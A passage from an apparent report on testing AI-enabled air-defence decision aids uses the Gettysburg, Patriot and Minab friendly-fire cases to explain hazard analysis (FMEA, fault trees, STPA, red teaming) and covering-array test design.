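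Some evidence suggested that the jet was not an anti-ship cruise missile. According to Liberty Nation, an opinion site, the pilot said in an account posted online that the jet was at 17,000 feet and descending at about 300 knots. Anti-ship cruise missiles usually approach much lower.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this type, offered an unofficial explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* in February 2025, before the Navy published its findings. He wrote that a single program in the ship's combat system was delaying three kinds of message: IFF replies, the position reports that friendly aircraft send over Link 16, and reports from electronic-warfare operators, who recognise aircraft by their radar emissions. If he is right, three apparently independent ways of recognising a friend had a common cause of failure. Press accounts of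 the official report confirm faults in IFF and in the Link 16 position reports, but do not attribute them to one program.

Eyer also wrote that one operator did receive a valid IFF reply from the jet. The crew then reduced radar coverage for the helicopter, and when the radar found the jet again, someone labelled it an incoming missile. The Uber test car similarly lost the pedestrian's history each time it changed her label. Another operator identified the jet from its emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the system.

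### What the Navy knew beforehand

The Navy knew about many of these conditions before that night. Business Insider reported that early in the deployment it had found "significant degradation" in the system that lets the Gettysburg exchange tracks and identities with other units. Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks, and IFF had failed repeatedly. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

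The remaining conditions were mostly routine, since watch changes, helicopter landings and radar faults occur on any long deployment. Nobody seems to have been responsible for assessing their combined risk. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess "the total risk accumulated" in the strike group. Crews had also not properly reported the equipment faults up the chain of command, which would have made an accurate assessment difficult.

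Published accounts of the investigation mention no test or exercise that had combined faulty IFF, a degraded link, reduced radar coverage and a new watch. The Navy may have run one without disclosing it, but the two-day exercise left little time for it. A strike group official told investigators that participants had to work through a list and never had the chance to discover a failure and try again.

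A tester who read only the Navy's official summary might make the mistake of testing the crew with working equipment. In that summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blames a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning crew members who speak up to stop a mistake. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, but describes the IFF malfunction a few paragraphs later. Both statements can be true if "mechanical" excludes software.

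Testing only the equipment would be the opposite mistake, and just as bad. Investigators found that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The investigators also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on what the ship's technology showed them, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

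A tester could adapt the night for the notional aid as follows:

1. Stage an attack on the airfield, so that the watch officer expects another.
2. Cut the data link for three hours, then restore it without the position reports from friendly aircraft.
3. Send a friendly jet home and let the aid receive one valid IFF reply.
4. Freeze the IFF display and block part of the radar's view until the aid drops the track.
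5. Change the watch officer without mentioning the IFF fault.
6. Restore the radar and record how the aid labels the jet, what it recommends and what the officer does.

If the radar gap comes before the IFF reply, the aid can attach the reply to the new track, but if the gap comes afterwards, the jet may reappear with no identity. A test plan could therefore include every condition and still miss the failure if it didn't specify their timing.

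### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. The battery's crew had left it running automatically while they took cover, and it had wrongly identified the F-16 as an enemy, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

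The Tornado is the best documented of these cases. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Patriot crew queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe) and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The board found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's path changed.

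The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power. Ground crew had checked it before the flight and found it working, but certain power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for returning with a broken IFF, but the aircrew thought theirs was working and had no reason to follow it.

The crew may also have counted one broken transponder as two pieces of evidence. Patriot used the lack of an IFF response as one of its criteria for identifying hostile missiles, and the crew may then have taken the unanswered query as confirmation of the system's label.

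The battery was also poorly connected because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. It could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so it lacked the wider air picture, which the board thought would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, and the board suspected that poor communications had contributed to this too. The delay in delivering the equipment may therefore have removed two safeguards. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but loading them would not have produced a reply if the Tornado's power failure had also disabled Mode 1.

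A wider review by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly" in the war and in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, queries had overloaded aircraft transponders in earlier tests and exercises. A test with one battery and a few aircraft might never have produced that fault. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of operational testing, said tests in the early 1990s had already revealed communications problems in identifying friendly aircraft. The department had failed to act on serious weaknesses that testers had found.

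Numbers also worked against the Patriot crews. They engaged nine ballistic missiles during the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. For example, suppose the system recognised every missile but mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile. It would raise 50 alarms:

9 true alarms + 41,000 × 0.001 = 9 + 41

That means 82 per cent of the alarms would be false. A test with 50 missiles and 50 friendly flights would have a 95 per cent chance of producing no false alarms, and would make the system look almost perfect. The real error rate was evidently much lower than one in 1,000, but the Defense Science Board made the same general point that, with millions of possible encounters between Patriot units and friendly aircraft, even very rare failures could cause deaths.

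Patriot did well at the main job the Army had prepared it for. Eight of the nine engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. The system ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when people have little time to check, but it was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft. A good test result under one mix of traffic is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform under another.

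### What carries over to learned components

The systems in these accidents were largely rule-based. Engineers programmed Patriot's classification criteria, and published accounts of the Gettysburg describe faults in conventional software and incorrect labels applied by the crew. Neither case shows how a learned vision model or a language-model recommender fails.

The lessons about the conditions around the classifier apply best to AI-enabled systems. A learned model cannot use an IFF reply that never arrives or a track that a broken link fails to deliver. It faces the same imbalance between friendly and hostile aircraft, and a new watch officer can be just as unaware of its faults. Operators may also trust it out of habit, although experiments with operators are better evidence for that than two accidents.

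The reasons for wrong labels in past accidents apply less well to AI vision models. The Tornado inquiry could compare Patriot's criteria with the jet's flight path and conclude that the criteria were too broad. Engineers could then tighten them and work out which flight paths still matched. A vision model has no comparable list of criteria, so testers have to estimate its errors from samples. Retraining it to fix one error may also introduce others.

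A learned model's accuracy can also fall sharply when conditions change. Air Force Times reported that Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The technology is changing quickly, so these figures should not be taken as Maven's accuracy today, but they are a good reason to include bad weather in a compound test.

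Learned components could also prevent some accidents like the earlier ones. A model trained on many flight paths might distinguish a descending Tornado from a missile better than Patriot's broad criteria did. The accident record is not enough to determine whether the newer systems are safer overall. It also contains no case in which a recommender gave a crew a fluent argument for a wrong identification, so testers will have to construct that scenario.

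### The strike on the school in Minab

The missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 seems to have been caused by old data, not by jammed links or faulty sensors. The preliminary findings of a US military investigation held the United States responsible, according to two officials quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Officers at Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to TRT World's summary of New York Times reporting. The officials said it was still unclear why nobody had verified the data.

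A separate, independent investigation reached Central Command in April. An official told KEYT that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. But five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released the findings, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Most public information therefore comes from officials and unnamed sources, and could change when the full findings appear.

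The two main accounts of how the old data survived review call for different tests. In the first, which The Decoder attributes to the Los Angeles Times, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note, but others missed it and the relevant computer systems did not exchange information. In the second, senior officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes this account to three sources who spoke to CNN. Both may be true. A tester could check for the first failure by putting a correction in one database and seeing whether it reaches the target list, but that would not show whether a commander in a hurry would override a warning that did arrive.

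The role of AI is unresolved. The disputed reports that Claude generated targets on the first day do not establish that the school was one of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Such an error may or may not have passed through an AI system. The findings reported so far do not attribute the choice of target to an AI component, but they also do not rule out that AI sped up the process and left less time for checking.

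Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, whatever software was involved. The case supports a simple test for any decision aid that draws on stored intelligence. Testers can give it a record that was correct years ago but is now wrong, and check whether anyone who relies on the output can tell how old the record is.

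### Comparing the cases

The table covers the three best-documented cases. The Minab entries rest on press reports of unpublished findings.

| Condition | Gettysburg, 2024 | Tornado, 2003 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Intermittent IFF faults; new watch unaware of them | No IFF reply; probable power failure with no cockpit warning | Outdated intelligence about the site |
| Links | Link 16 degraded for weeks and down for three hours that evening | Communications equipment in transit; contact by relay | Systems reportedly did not share an analyst's note |
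| Sensing and classification | Main radar coverage reduced; radar aircraft had trouble | Classification criteria too broad | No sensor fault reported |
| People | Watch change, fatigue, too much reliance on technology | Trained to trust the system; about a minute to decide | Warnings to recheck data reportedly ignored |
| Preparation | Seven of the previous 45 days with the group | Training on generic threats, not those specific to Iraq | Data reportedly not verified before the strike |
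| Pressure | Missile and drone attack hours earlier | Watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles | First day of a large air campaign |
| Known beforehand | IFF and link faults; little joint training | Poor IFF performance in exercises | Age of some intelligence, according to CNN's sources |

Conditions that recur across the table are good candidates for testing, but their recurrence does not show how dangerous they are. Navy officials said the IFF software fault was not limited to the Gettysburg, and more than 30 US surface warships took part in the fighting, yet only the Gettysburg was reported to have shot down a US jet. The fault was evidently not enough on its own to cause a shootdown. To measure its effect, testers would need to know how often it was present on uneventful nights, and no such figures are public. For example, suppose IFF was faulty on every night with an accident. If it was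 also faulty on half of all uneventful nights, the fault doubles the odds of an accident. If it was faulty on only one uneventful night in 100, it multiplies the odds by 100.

Lists of accidents also leave out failures that, by luck, caused no damage. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American drone by mistake, but a second fault, a technical malfunction in the ship's radar system, kept the missiles from reaching it, according to Business Insider. A tester who studied only aircraft losses would miss this case, although the decision to fire was as serious a mistake as if the drone had been destroyed.

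Hindsight makes the right decision look easier than it was. Investigators judged the Gettysburg captain's decision against the "totality of information" available, but that information was spread across several consoles, radio circuits and ships. They concluded that the captain was wrong to fire, and they may be right. But to reproduce the decision fairly, a tester needs to know what each person could see and hear at each moment, and much of the public record is redacted. Even the Defense Science Board, which had access to secret material, found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents.

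Some accidents cannot yet be used to design tests. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during Iranian attacks, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that the cause was under investigation, and no findings appear to be public. The accident sounds very similar to the Gettysburg case, but without findings a tester would have to guess at the conditions that led to it.

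Repairs also make an exact replay of the accident less useful. The Navy has spent more than $55 million fixing software problems in the combat system that the Gettysburg and other warships use. The repaired system might easily pass a test that repeated the events of 22 December, but a friendly jet with a failed transponder could still return to the ship during a link outage, just after a change of watch.

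## Finding the dangerous combinations before testing

Accident reports show which combinations of conditions have already caused harm. A team planning tests for a new decision aid also has to look for combinations that have not happened yet. It can start before there is software to run, by consulting the design documents and the people who will operate the aid.

### Drawing the mission thread

A mission thread is the ordered list of steps from detecting an object to acting on it. The team marks the data that each step needs and whatever that data depends on. A thread for the notional air-defence aid might look like this:

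| Step | Data it needs | What the data depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Radar tracks an object | Radar echoes | Line of sight, clock |
| 2. Vision model classifies it | Camera image | Clear air, suitable training data |
| 3. IFF set queries it | Coded reply | Radio, working transponder, current codes |
| 4. Neighbouring unit sends friendly tracks | Position, identity, time of measurement | Radio, relay, clock |
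| 5. Fusion engine assigns an identity | Output of steps 1 to 4 | Clock, confidence scores |
| 6. Recommender ranks options | Track list, rules for opening fire | Step 5, current version of the rules |
| 7. Watch officer decides | Ranked options, map, pilot's answer by voice | Radio, briefing from the previous officer |

Anything that appears in several rows of the last column is a possible common cause. Here radio appears in steps 3, 4 and 7, and the clock in steps 1, 4 and 5.

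Larwood and colleagues draw a similar diagram with separate lanes for the human and the machine. Wherever an arrow crosses between lanes, the analysts list what could go wrong, then trace each problem back to its causes and forward to its effects. In their imagined air-traffic aid, one problem is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. The cause might be unusual input data or a landing sequence that keeps changing. The controller might then start ignoring the aid, or follow it without understanding why. Later steps can dampen or amplify a fault, but Larwood and colleagues offer no fixed procedure for working out which, so the tracing depends on how well the analysts know the system.

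### Four methods

The thread shows how the parts connect. To work out what could go wrong, the team can use four established methods, each with a different starting point:

| Method | Starting point | What it can reveal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes and effects analysis | One fault in one part | Cascades from that fault | Two faults together |
| Fault tree | One harmful outcome | Sets of faults that cause it | Order of events; harm without a fault |
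| System-theoretic process analysis | One decision or command | Unsafe interactions, even with nothing broken | No probabilities |
| Failure path testing | One sequence of events | Problems of order, timing and recovery | Sequences nobody wrote down |

### Single faults and fault trees

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component could fail, with the cause and effect of each failure. The analyst then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied FMEA to a car's collision-avoidance system, using scores from 1 to 5, so the risk priority number could range from 1 to 125.

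Suppose an analyst rates the severity of a late data link in the air-defence aid as 2, because IFF will still identify friends. Multiplying that by 4 for likelihood and 2 for detection gives 16. The analyst also rates the severity of a missed IFF reply as 2, because the data link will supply the identity. With 3 for likelihood and 3 for detection, the result is 18. Both faults look minor, but each severity score depends on the other safeguard working, and no row covers both faults together. Sulaman and colleagues call this restriction to single causes a general limitation of FMEA.

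Likelihood scores are also a poor guide to enemy action. In the car analysis, the lowest total among the 21 faults was 15, for an attacker posing as one of the system's measuring devices. The analyst gave this fault the maximum severity but the minimum likelihood. The low likelihood may be reasonable for a family car, but an enemy will look for the attack that works, so a military team should score attacks by how feasible they are.

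Fault trees show how faults can combine to cause harm. Bell Laboratories developed them in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016). The analyst starts with a harmful outcome and works down to its causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it are necessary, and an OR gate means any one is enough. The analyst then looks for the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic events that produce the outcome.

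For the aid, take the outcome "a friendly jet has no identity on the officer's screen". This requires both IFF and the data link to fail. IFF can fail because of jamming (J), a broken transponder (T) or a wing blocking the antenna (W). The link can fail because of jamming (J), a network delay (D) or a neighbour that has lost track of the jet (L). The tree reduces to

(J or T or W) and (J or D or L) = J or (T and D) or (T and L) or (W and D) or (W and L)

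There are five minimal cut sets. Jamming alone is enough to cause the failure. Another cut set is the pair W and D, an interaction that the separate tests of the link and IFF missed.

The result depends on the analyst entering jamming as the same event in both branches. If "IFF jammed" and "link jammed" are separate events, the tree has nine pairs and no single cause. Multiplying their probabilities would also understate the chance of losing both IFF and the link, as with the three radio safeguards earlier.

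For shared causes that nobody has identified, engineers add a common-cause term. One simple version assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures affects both safeguards at once. If each fails with probability p, the chance of losing both is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 5 per cent and β at 10 per cent, this gives 0.7 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent if the failures were independent. Engineers usually base β on experience with similar equipment, which they may not have for a new AI component.

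A safeguard can depend on the component whose failure it is meant to handle. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft with a system for clearing smoke if a battery malfunctioned. When a battery did malfunction, the fault also cut power to the system's valves.

An ordinary AND gate also ignores the order of events. In the replay of the Gettysburg night, it mattered whether the IFF reply came before or after the radar gap, but a basic fault tree would treat both cases the same.

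### Looking for unsafe decisions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with decisions and commands, so it can reveal dangers that arise even when every part works as designed. In one example from Leveson and Thomas, a Navy pilot followed a test plan by aiming at the aircraft ahead and firing a dummy missile. The software's designers had programmed it to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile.

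The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends STPA for autonomous systems, and the same four steps work for a decision aid:

1. Define the losses and hazards. The losses here are dead aircrew and a damaged airfield. A hazard is a state of the whole system that could lead to a loss, such as "the unit fires on a friendly aircraft" (H-1) or "the unit fails to stop an attacker" (H-2). A stale data feed is a possible cause of a hazard, so it belongs in a later step.
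2. Draw the control structure, which shows who directs what and what information comes back. The recommender advises the officer, and the officer orders the unit to fire. The sensors and data link return tracks and identities.
3. List the unsafe control actions, meaning commands or recommendations that could lead to a hazard in a particular situation.
4. Write loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen.

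A recommendation can count as a control action even if the officer can reject it, because Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from obedience. They also advise analysts to keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists. The team therefore cannot dismiss a bad recommendation by assuming the officer will catch it.

Step 3 checks four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. For "recommend engagement", these might be:

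| Type | Unsafe action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The recommender does not recommend engagement when an attacker is approaching | H-2 |
| Given | It recommends engagement while the friendly-track feed is stale | H-1 |
| Wrong time or order | It recommends engagement before an aircraft has had time to answer IFF | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | It keeps recommending engagement after IFF has identified a friend | H-1 |

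### Working through the stale feed

Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, divides loss scenarios into four classes. Applied to the stale friendly-track feed, they give four different explanations:

- **Unsafe decision:** the track list shows that the feed is 90 seconds old, but the recommender's instructions do not say what to do about it.
- **Misleading information:** a relay stamps old messages with the current time, so the feed looks fresh.
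- **Unsafe delivery:** the recommender advises holding fire, but a slow network delivers an earlier recommendation to engage, and the officer sees that one last.
- **Unsafe action without the recommendation:** the officer sees an unidentified aircraft on the outdated map and fires without waiting for advice.

For each class, Thomas asks analysts to look for causes both with and without a component failure. In the misleading-information class, a jammer that cuts the link is a failure, but a network delay within the specification is not. The analysts also need to explain why IFF does not identify the jet. If the jet's wing is blocking the antenna, the complete scenario combines a delayed link, a relay that replaces timestamps and a missed IFF reply.

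These scenarios can expose missing requirements. Thomas gives the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When its legs deployed during descent, they vibrated enough for the sensors to signal a landing. The software shut down the engines in mid-air, and the lander crashed. The software needed a rule preventing engine shutdown before touchdown, but the safety assessment had relied on failure-based methods and did not identify that requirement.

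The obvious rule for the aid, "never recommend engagement while the feed is stale", has two problems. Testers cannot check it until someone defines "stale", and an enemy could exploit it by jamming the link to stop the aid from recommending any defence, which would create hazard H-2.

Suppose the fusion engine can match a report to a track only if they are within 1 kilometre of each other. If a jet flying at 250 metres a second starts turning at 3 degrees a second, its predicted position stays within 1 kilometre of the true one for about 12 seconds. Suppose also that the officer needs 60 seconds to stop an attacker. The team could then write this requirement:

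*If the newest message on the friendly-track feed is more than 12 seconds old, counted from the time of measurement, the recommender shall rank identification above engagement for every track that has no valid IFF reply and is more than 60 seconds' flight from the airfield. For closer tracks without a valid reply, it shall still offer engagement and shall show the age of the feed beside that option.*

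Testers can turn this into specific runs:

- Send a friendly jet towards the airfield with no IFF reply. While it is 100 seconds away, let the feed's age pass 12 seconds and check that identification ranks first.
- Repeat the run with a feed that is 30 seconds old but has a timestamp only 1 second old. If the aid trusts that timestamp, it will fail, and the designers will have to preserve the original time of measurement.
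- Send an attacker to within 50 seconds of the airfield while the feed is stale, and check that the aid still offers engagement.
- Leave the link working but send no friendly tracks, then cut the link. The aid should be able to tell an empty sky from a dead feed.

The last run may require another design change, such as having the neighbouring unit send regular messages even when it has no tracks to report. The Gettysburg's crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, so an empty feed would have seemed to confirm this.

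### Following a failure path

In failure path testing, testers follow a sequence of events that could end in an error or harm. The Department of Defense suggests testing with invalid inputs, slow networks, overloaded computers and simultaneous requests. Testers then check whether the system reports the problem, recovers, or at least loses functions in a controlled way. This requires working software, so a team will usually do it after the other analyses.

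One path to failure in the aid might begin when the data link drops and the fusion engine keeps the last known tracks. A friendly jet turns and misses an IFF query, so the engine opens a new track for an unknown aircraft. The link then returns and delivers 90 seconds of old messages at once. If the engine treats them as current, it may give the jet's identity to another aircraft.

A test that stops when the communications link returns would miss failures that appear afterward. Automated tests can repeat the sequence after every software update, but they cannot cover every path through a complex system. The Department of Defense warns that some faults may not appear immediately during testing.

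### How many hazards the methods find

The evidence comparing these methods is limited and does not show that any one of them is enough. In *A Controlled Experiment*, 21 students formed three groups of seven and analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The groups rotated between methods:

| Method | Average share of reported requirements | Average time |
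|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 88 minutes |

The shares add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that *A Controlled Experiment* divided each method's count by the total of all three lists. If so, the percentages show how long each method's list was relative to the others, not what proportion of all hazards it found. Three methods that each found every hazard would all score 33 per cent. STPA also covered the most types of requirement, with a median of 70 per cent, compared with 60 for FMEA and 30 for fault trees.

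The car study found a smaller difference. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, with 13 common to both, so each method missed eight or nine that the other found. Sulaman and colleagues had only one analyst for each method and did not intend a numerical comparison. STPA gave more detail about communication errors, including delays, which makes it especially useful for degraded communications.

These results do not support Leveson and Thomas's 2018 claim that STPA had found every scenario that older methods found in all the comparisons they knew of. They also said that STPA took much less time and fewer resources, but the students took longest with it. Experienced analysts may work faster, but the claims come from the method's developers, and the two studies are too small to confirm or refute them.

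The results also depend on the analyst's choices. In the car study, the STPA analyst rated a missing collision warning as negligible because the automatic brakes would still prevent a crash. The late link and missed IFF reply looked harmless in the FMEA example for the same reason: the analysis assumed another safeguard would still work.

A military example suggests that STPA is worth adding to existing checks. The Department of Defense reports that a team used it on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the required safety reviews but before flight tests. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some of the issues involved unclear handovers between the human and the software. A second review using another method might also have found some of these issues.

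### Thinking like an enemy

Red teams look for weaknesses from the enemy's point of view. For each step in the mission thread, they can ask what an enemy could change, what resources that would take and which other steps it would affect. A jammer that disrupts IFF, the data link and voice radio at once is an obvious choice. An enemy who has watched the airfield might also launch decoys just as friendly jets return, or attack during a change of watch.

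Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article, recommends that red teams include data scientists, operational planners, electronic-warfare specialists and liaison officers from allied forces. This mix makes sense because a data scientist may know how to fool the vision model but not when allied aircraft use the same route. The article also recommends letting red teams block deployment. That would make their findings harder to ignore, but a team focused on the aid's weaknesses might give too little weight to the danger of leaving the airfield without it.

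In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scenario without running the equipment. An exercise for the aid could involve a watch officer, a pilot, a radio technician and a maintenance engineer. The organiser introduces one event at a time, such as the link failing, then a new officer taking over, then an unidentified jet approaching. After each event, the participants explain what they would know and do. If the technician knows about the link but has no way to tell the new officer, the team has found another condition to test.

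Tabletop exercises are cheap and can expose problems with routine procedures. But participants describe how they think the system works, so the team has to check their answers against the real software. Red teams also rely on assumptions, and an enemy may not behave as they expect.

### Looking for what the analysts missed

All these methods depend on what the analysts can imagine. The car study allows a rough estimate of how much they missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If two independent searches find 21 and 22 hazards, with 13 in common, the estimated total is

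21 × 22 ÷ 13 ≈ 36

The two analysts found 30 problems, which leaves about six that neither found. This estimate is probably too low if both analysts overlooked the same kinds of problem. For example, neither found any human errors, although Sulaman and colleagues suggest this was because the system involved little human input.

A test team can use the same approach by having two groups analyse the aid separately and then comparing their lists. If the lists overlap very little, there are probably many more hazards to find. The groups should include people with different experience, since two groups of software engineers may both overlook the change of watch.

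The team can also test its analysts by giving them the design of a system that later had an accident, without telling them about the accident. If they miss the conditions that caused it, they may miss similar conditions in the new aid. This works only if the analysts do not recognise the case.

Even a good analysis will miss some dangerous combinations, so testers should reserve some runs for combinations nobody predicted, including some chosen by automated search. They should also investigate surprising results that cause no harm. For example, a run may count as a pass if the aid briefly loses a friendly jet's identity but recovers before making a recommendation. The team should still add that loss to the mission thread and ask what would happen if the link failed at the same moment.

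## Choosing which combinations to run and how many

A hazard analysis leaves the test team with a list of conditions that might combine badly, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the list. For the notional air-defence aid, the team might pick ten conditions with three levels each:

| Condition | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio jamming | None | Weak | Strong |
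| Friendly jet's transponder | Working | Intermittent | Off |
| Age of friendly tracks | 1 second | 30 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Timestamps | Correct | Missing | Replaced by a relay |
| Visibility | Clear | Haze | Fog |
| Radar coverage | Full | Partial | Brief gap |
| Friendly aircraft nearby | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Attackers | None | One | Several |
| Decoys | None | One | Several |
| Computer load | Low | Medium | High |

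Ten factors with three settings each can be combined in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways. If one simulated run of the whole chain takes ten minutes, running every combination once would take 410 days without a break. The team therefore has to choose which combinations to run, and the right choice depends on whether it wants to know if a combination can cause a failure or how often it does.

### Covering arrays

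A covering array is a compact set of test runs in which every combination of any *t* factor settings appears at least once. The number *t* is the array's strength. Take a simpler case with only four conditions, each either normal or faulty. There are 16 combinations, but five runs are enough to cover every pair of settings:

| Run | Data link | IFF reply | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On time | Received | Clear | Full |
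| 2 | On time | Missed | Hazy | Gap |
| 3 | Late | Received | Hazy | Gap |
| 4 | Late | Missed | Clear | Gap |
| 5 | Late | Missed | Hazy | Full |

Any two columns together contain all four pairs of settings. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that no smaller array does this. Runs 4 and 5 combine the late link with the missed reply, which never occur together when each is tested separately.

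The savings are much larger with ten three-level conditions. There are 45 ways to choose two conditions and nine ways to set each pair, so an array has to cover 405 pairs of settings, and each run covers 45. Nine runs would be enough if they never repeated a pair, but some repetition is unavoidable, and the minimum is 14, according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019).

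For higher strengths, mathematicians often know only that an array of a certain size exists. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) gives a 45-run array that covers every three-way combination of twelve three-level factors. Deleting two columns leaves an array for ten factors. The paper also gives a 183-run, four-way array for eleven factors, which the team can cut down in the same way.

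| Strength | Combinations to cover | Runs for ten conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 405 | 14 |
| Three-way | 3,240 | 45 or fewer |
| Four-way | 17,010 | 183 or fewer |

A weaker array also covers some larger combinations by accident, and the team can count them. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes using the share of combinations left untested as a guide to the remaining risk. Each run contains 120 three-way combinations, so 14 runs contain at most 1,680 and leave at least 48 per cent of the 3,240 untested. The untested combinations may all be harmless, so this percentage is not the probability of failure.

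Good arrays are harder to get than they should be. Grömping's *Towards Accessibility of Covering Arrays for Practitioners of Combinatorial Testing* reports that the best-known tables list the sizes of arrays but not the arrays themselves, and that NIST's ready-made library dates from 2008 and its arrays are often much larger than the smallest known. In an extreme case with 1,051 three-level factors, a mathematical construction gave a four-way array of 1,051 runs, while a commercial program needed 30,777. A team with ten conditions will have far fewer excess runs, and a few extra runs hardly matter in simulation.

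Some combinations are impossible. For instance, friendly tracks can't be only one second old when the data link is strongly jammed. If the team deletes a run containing that pair, it may also lose coverage of up to 44 other pairs. To avoid this, the team needs to enter the rule into the program before it builds the array.

### How many conditions a failure needs

Small arrays are useful only if failures usually require just a few conditions to occur together. The main evidence for this comes from NIST's studies of software failures. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives an example from 15 years of medical-device recalls. One device failed when its altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute, but neither setting caused the failure alone.

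In one web server, a single factor triggered about 40 per cent of the faults and two factors triggered another 30 per cent, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*. Three factors or fewer accounted for almost 90 per cent. Other programs show a similar pattern, and NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors. NIST calls testing all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", though it adds "within reason!"

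The evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests. In a summary of six studies, Kuhn described the data as "certainly not conclusive" and noted that one study used errors that researchers had planted. Any such record is also likely to be biased, because a failure that needs seven conditions will seldom occur, and when it does, engineers may never work out the cause.

The rule may apply less well to learned components. In conventional code, an interaction fault often sits in a single line, such as "if altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2", and programmers rarely write conditions with seven parts. A neural network has no such lines, and many small degradations can add up. For example, a learned fusion model might start with a ten-point margin between "friend" and "hostile" and lose 1.5 points for each of ten conditions at its worst level. The label would then change only when any seven or more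 conditions were at their worst. A 45-run, three-way array does not guarantee a run with at least seven conditions at their worst. If its runs resembled random draws, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of including one. For a failure that needed seven *particular* settings, the chance would be only 2 per cent.

A second difficulty is that a pass under one condition may not show that the system would pass under similar ones. An engineer who can read the code may be able to show that light and moderate haze follow the same path through it. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) warns that testers cannot make such inferences about untested scenarios when the system is a black box. It recommends that they first obtain and check a model of how the system makes its decisions, which is difficult for a large neural network.

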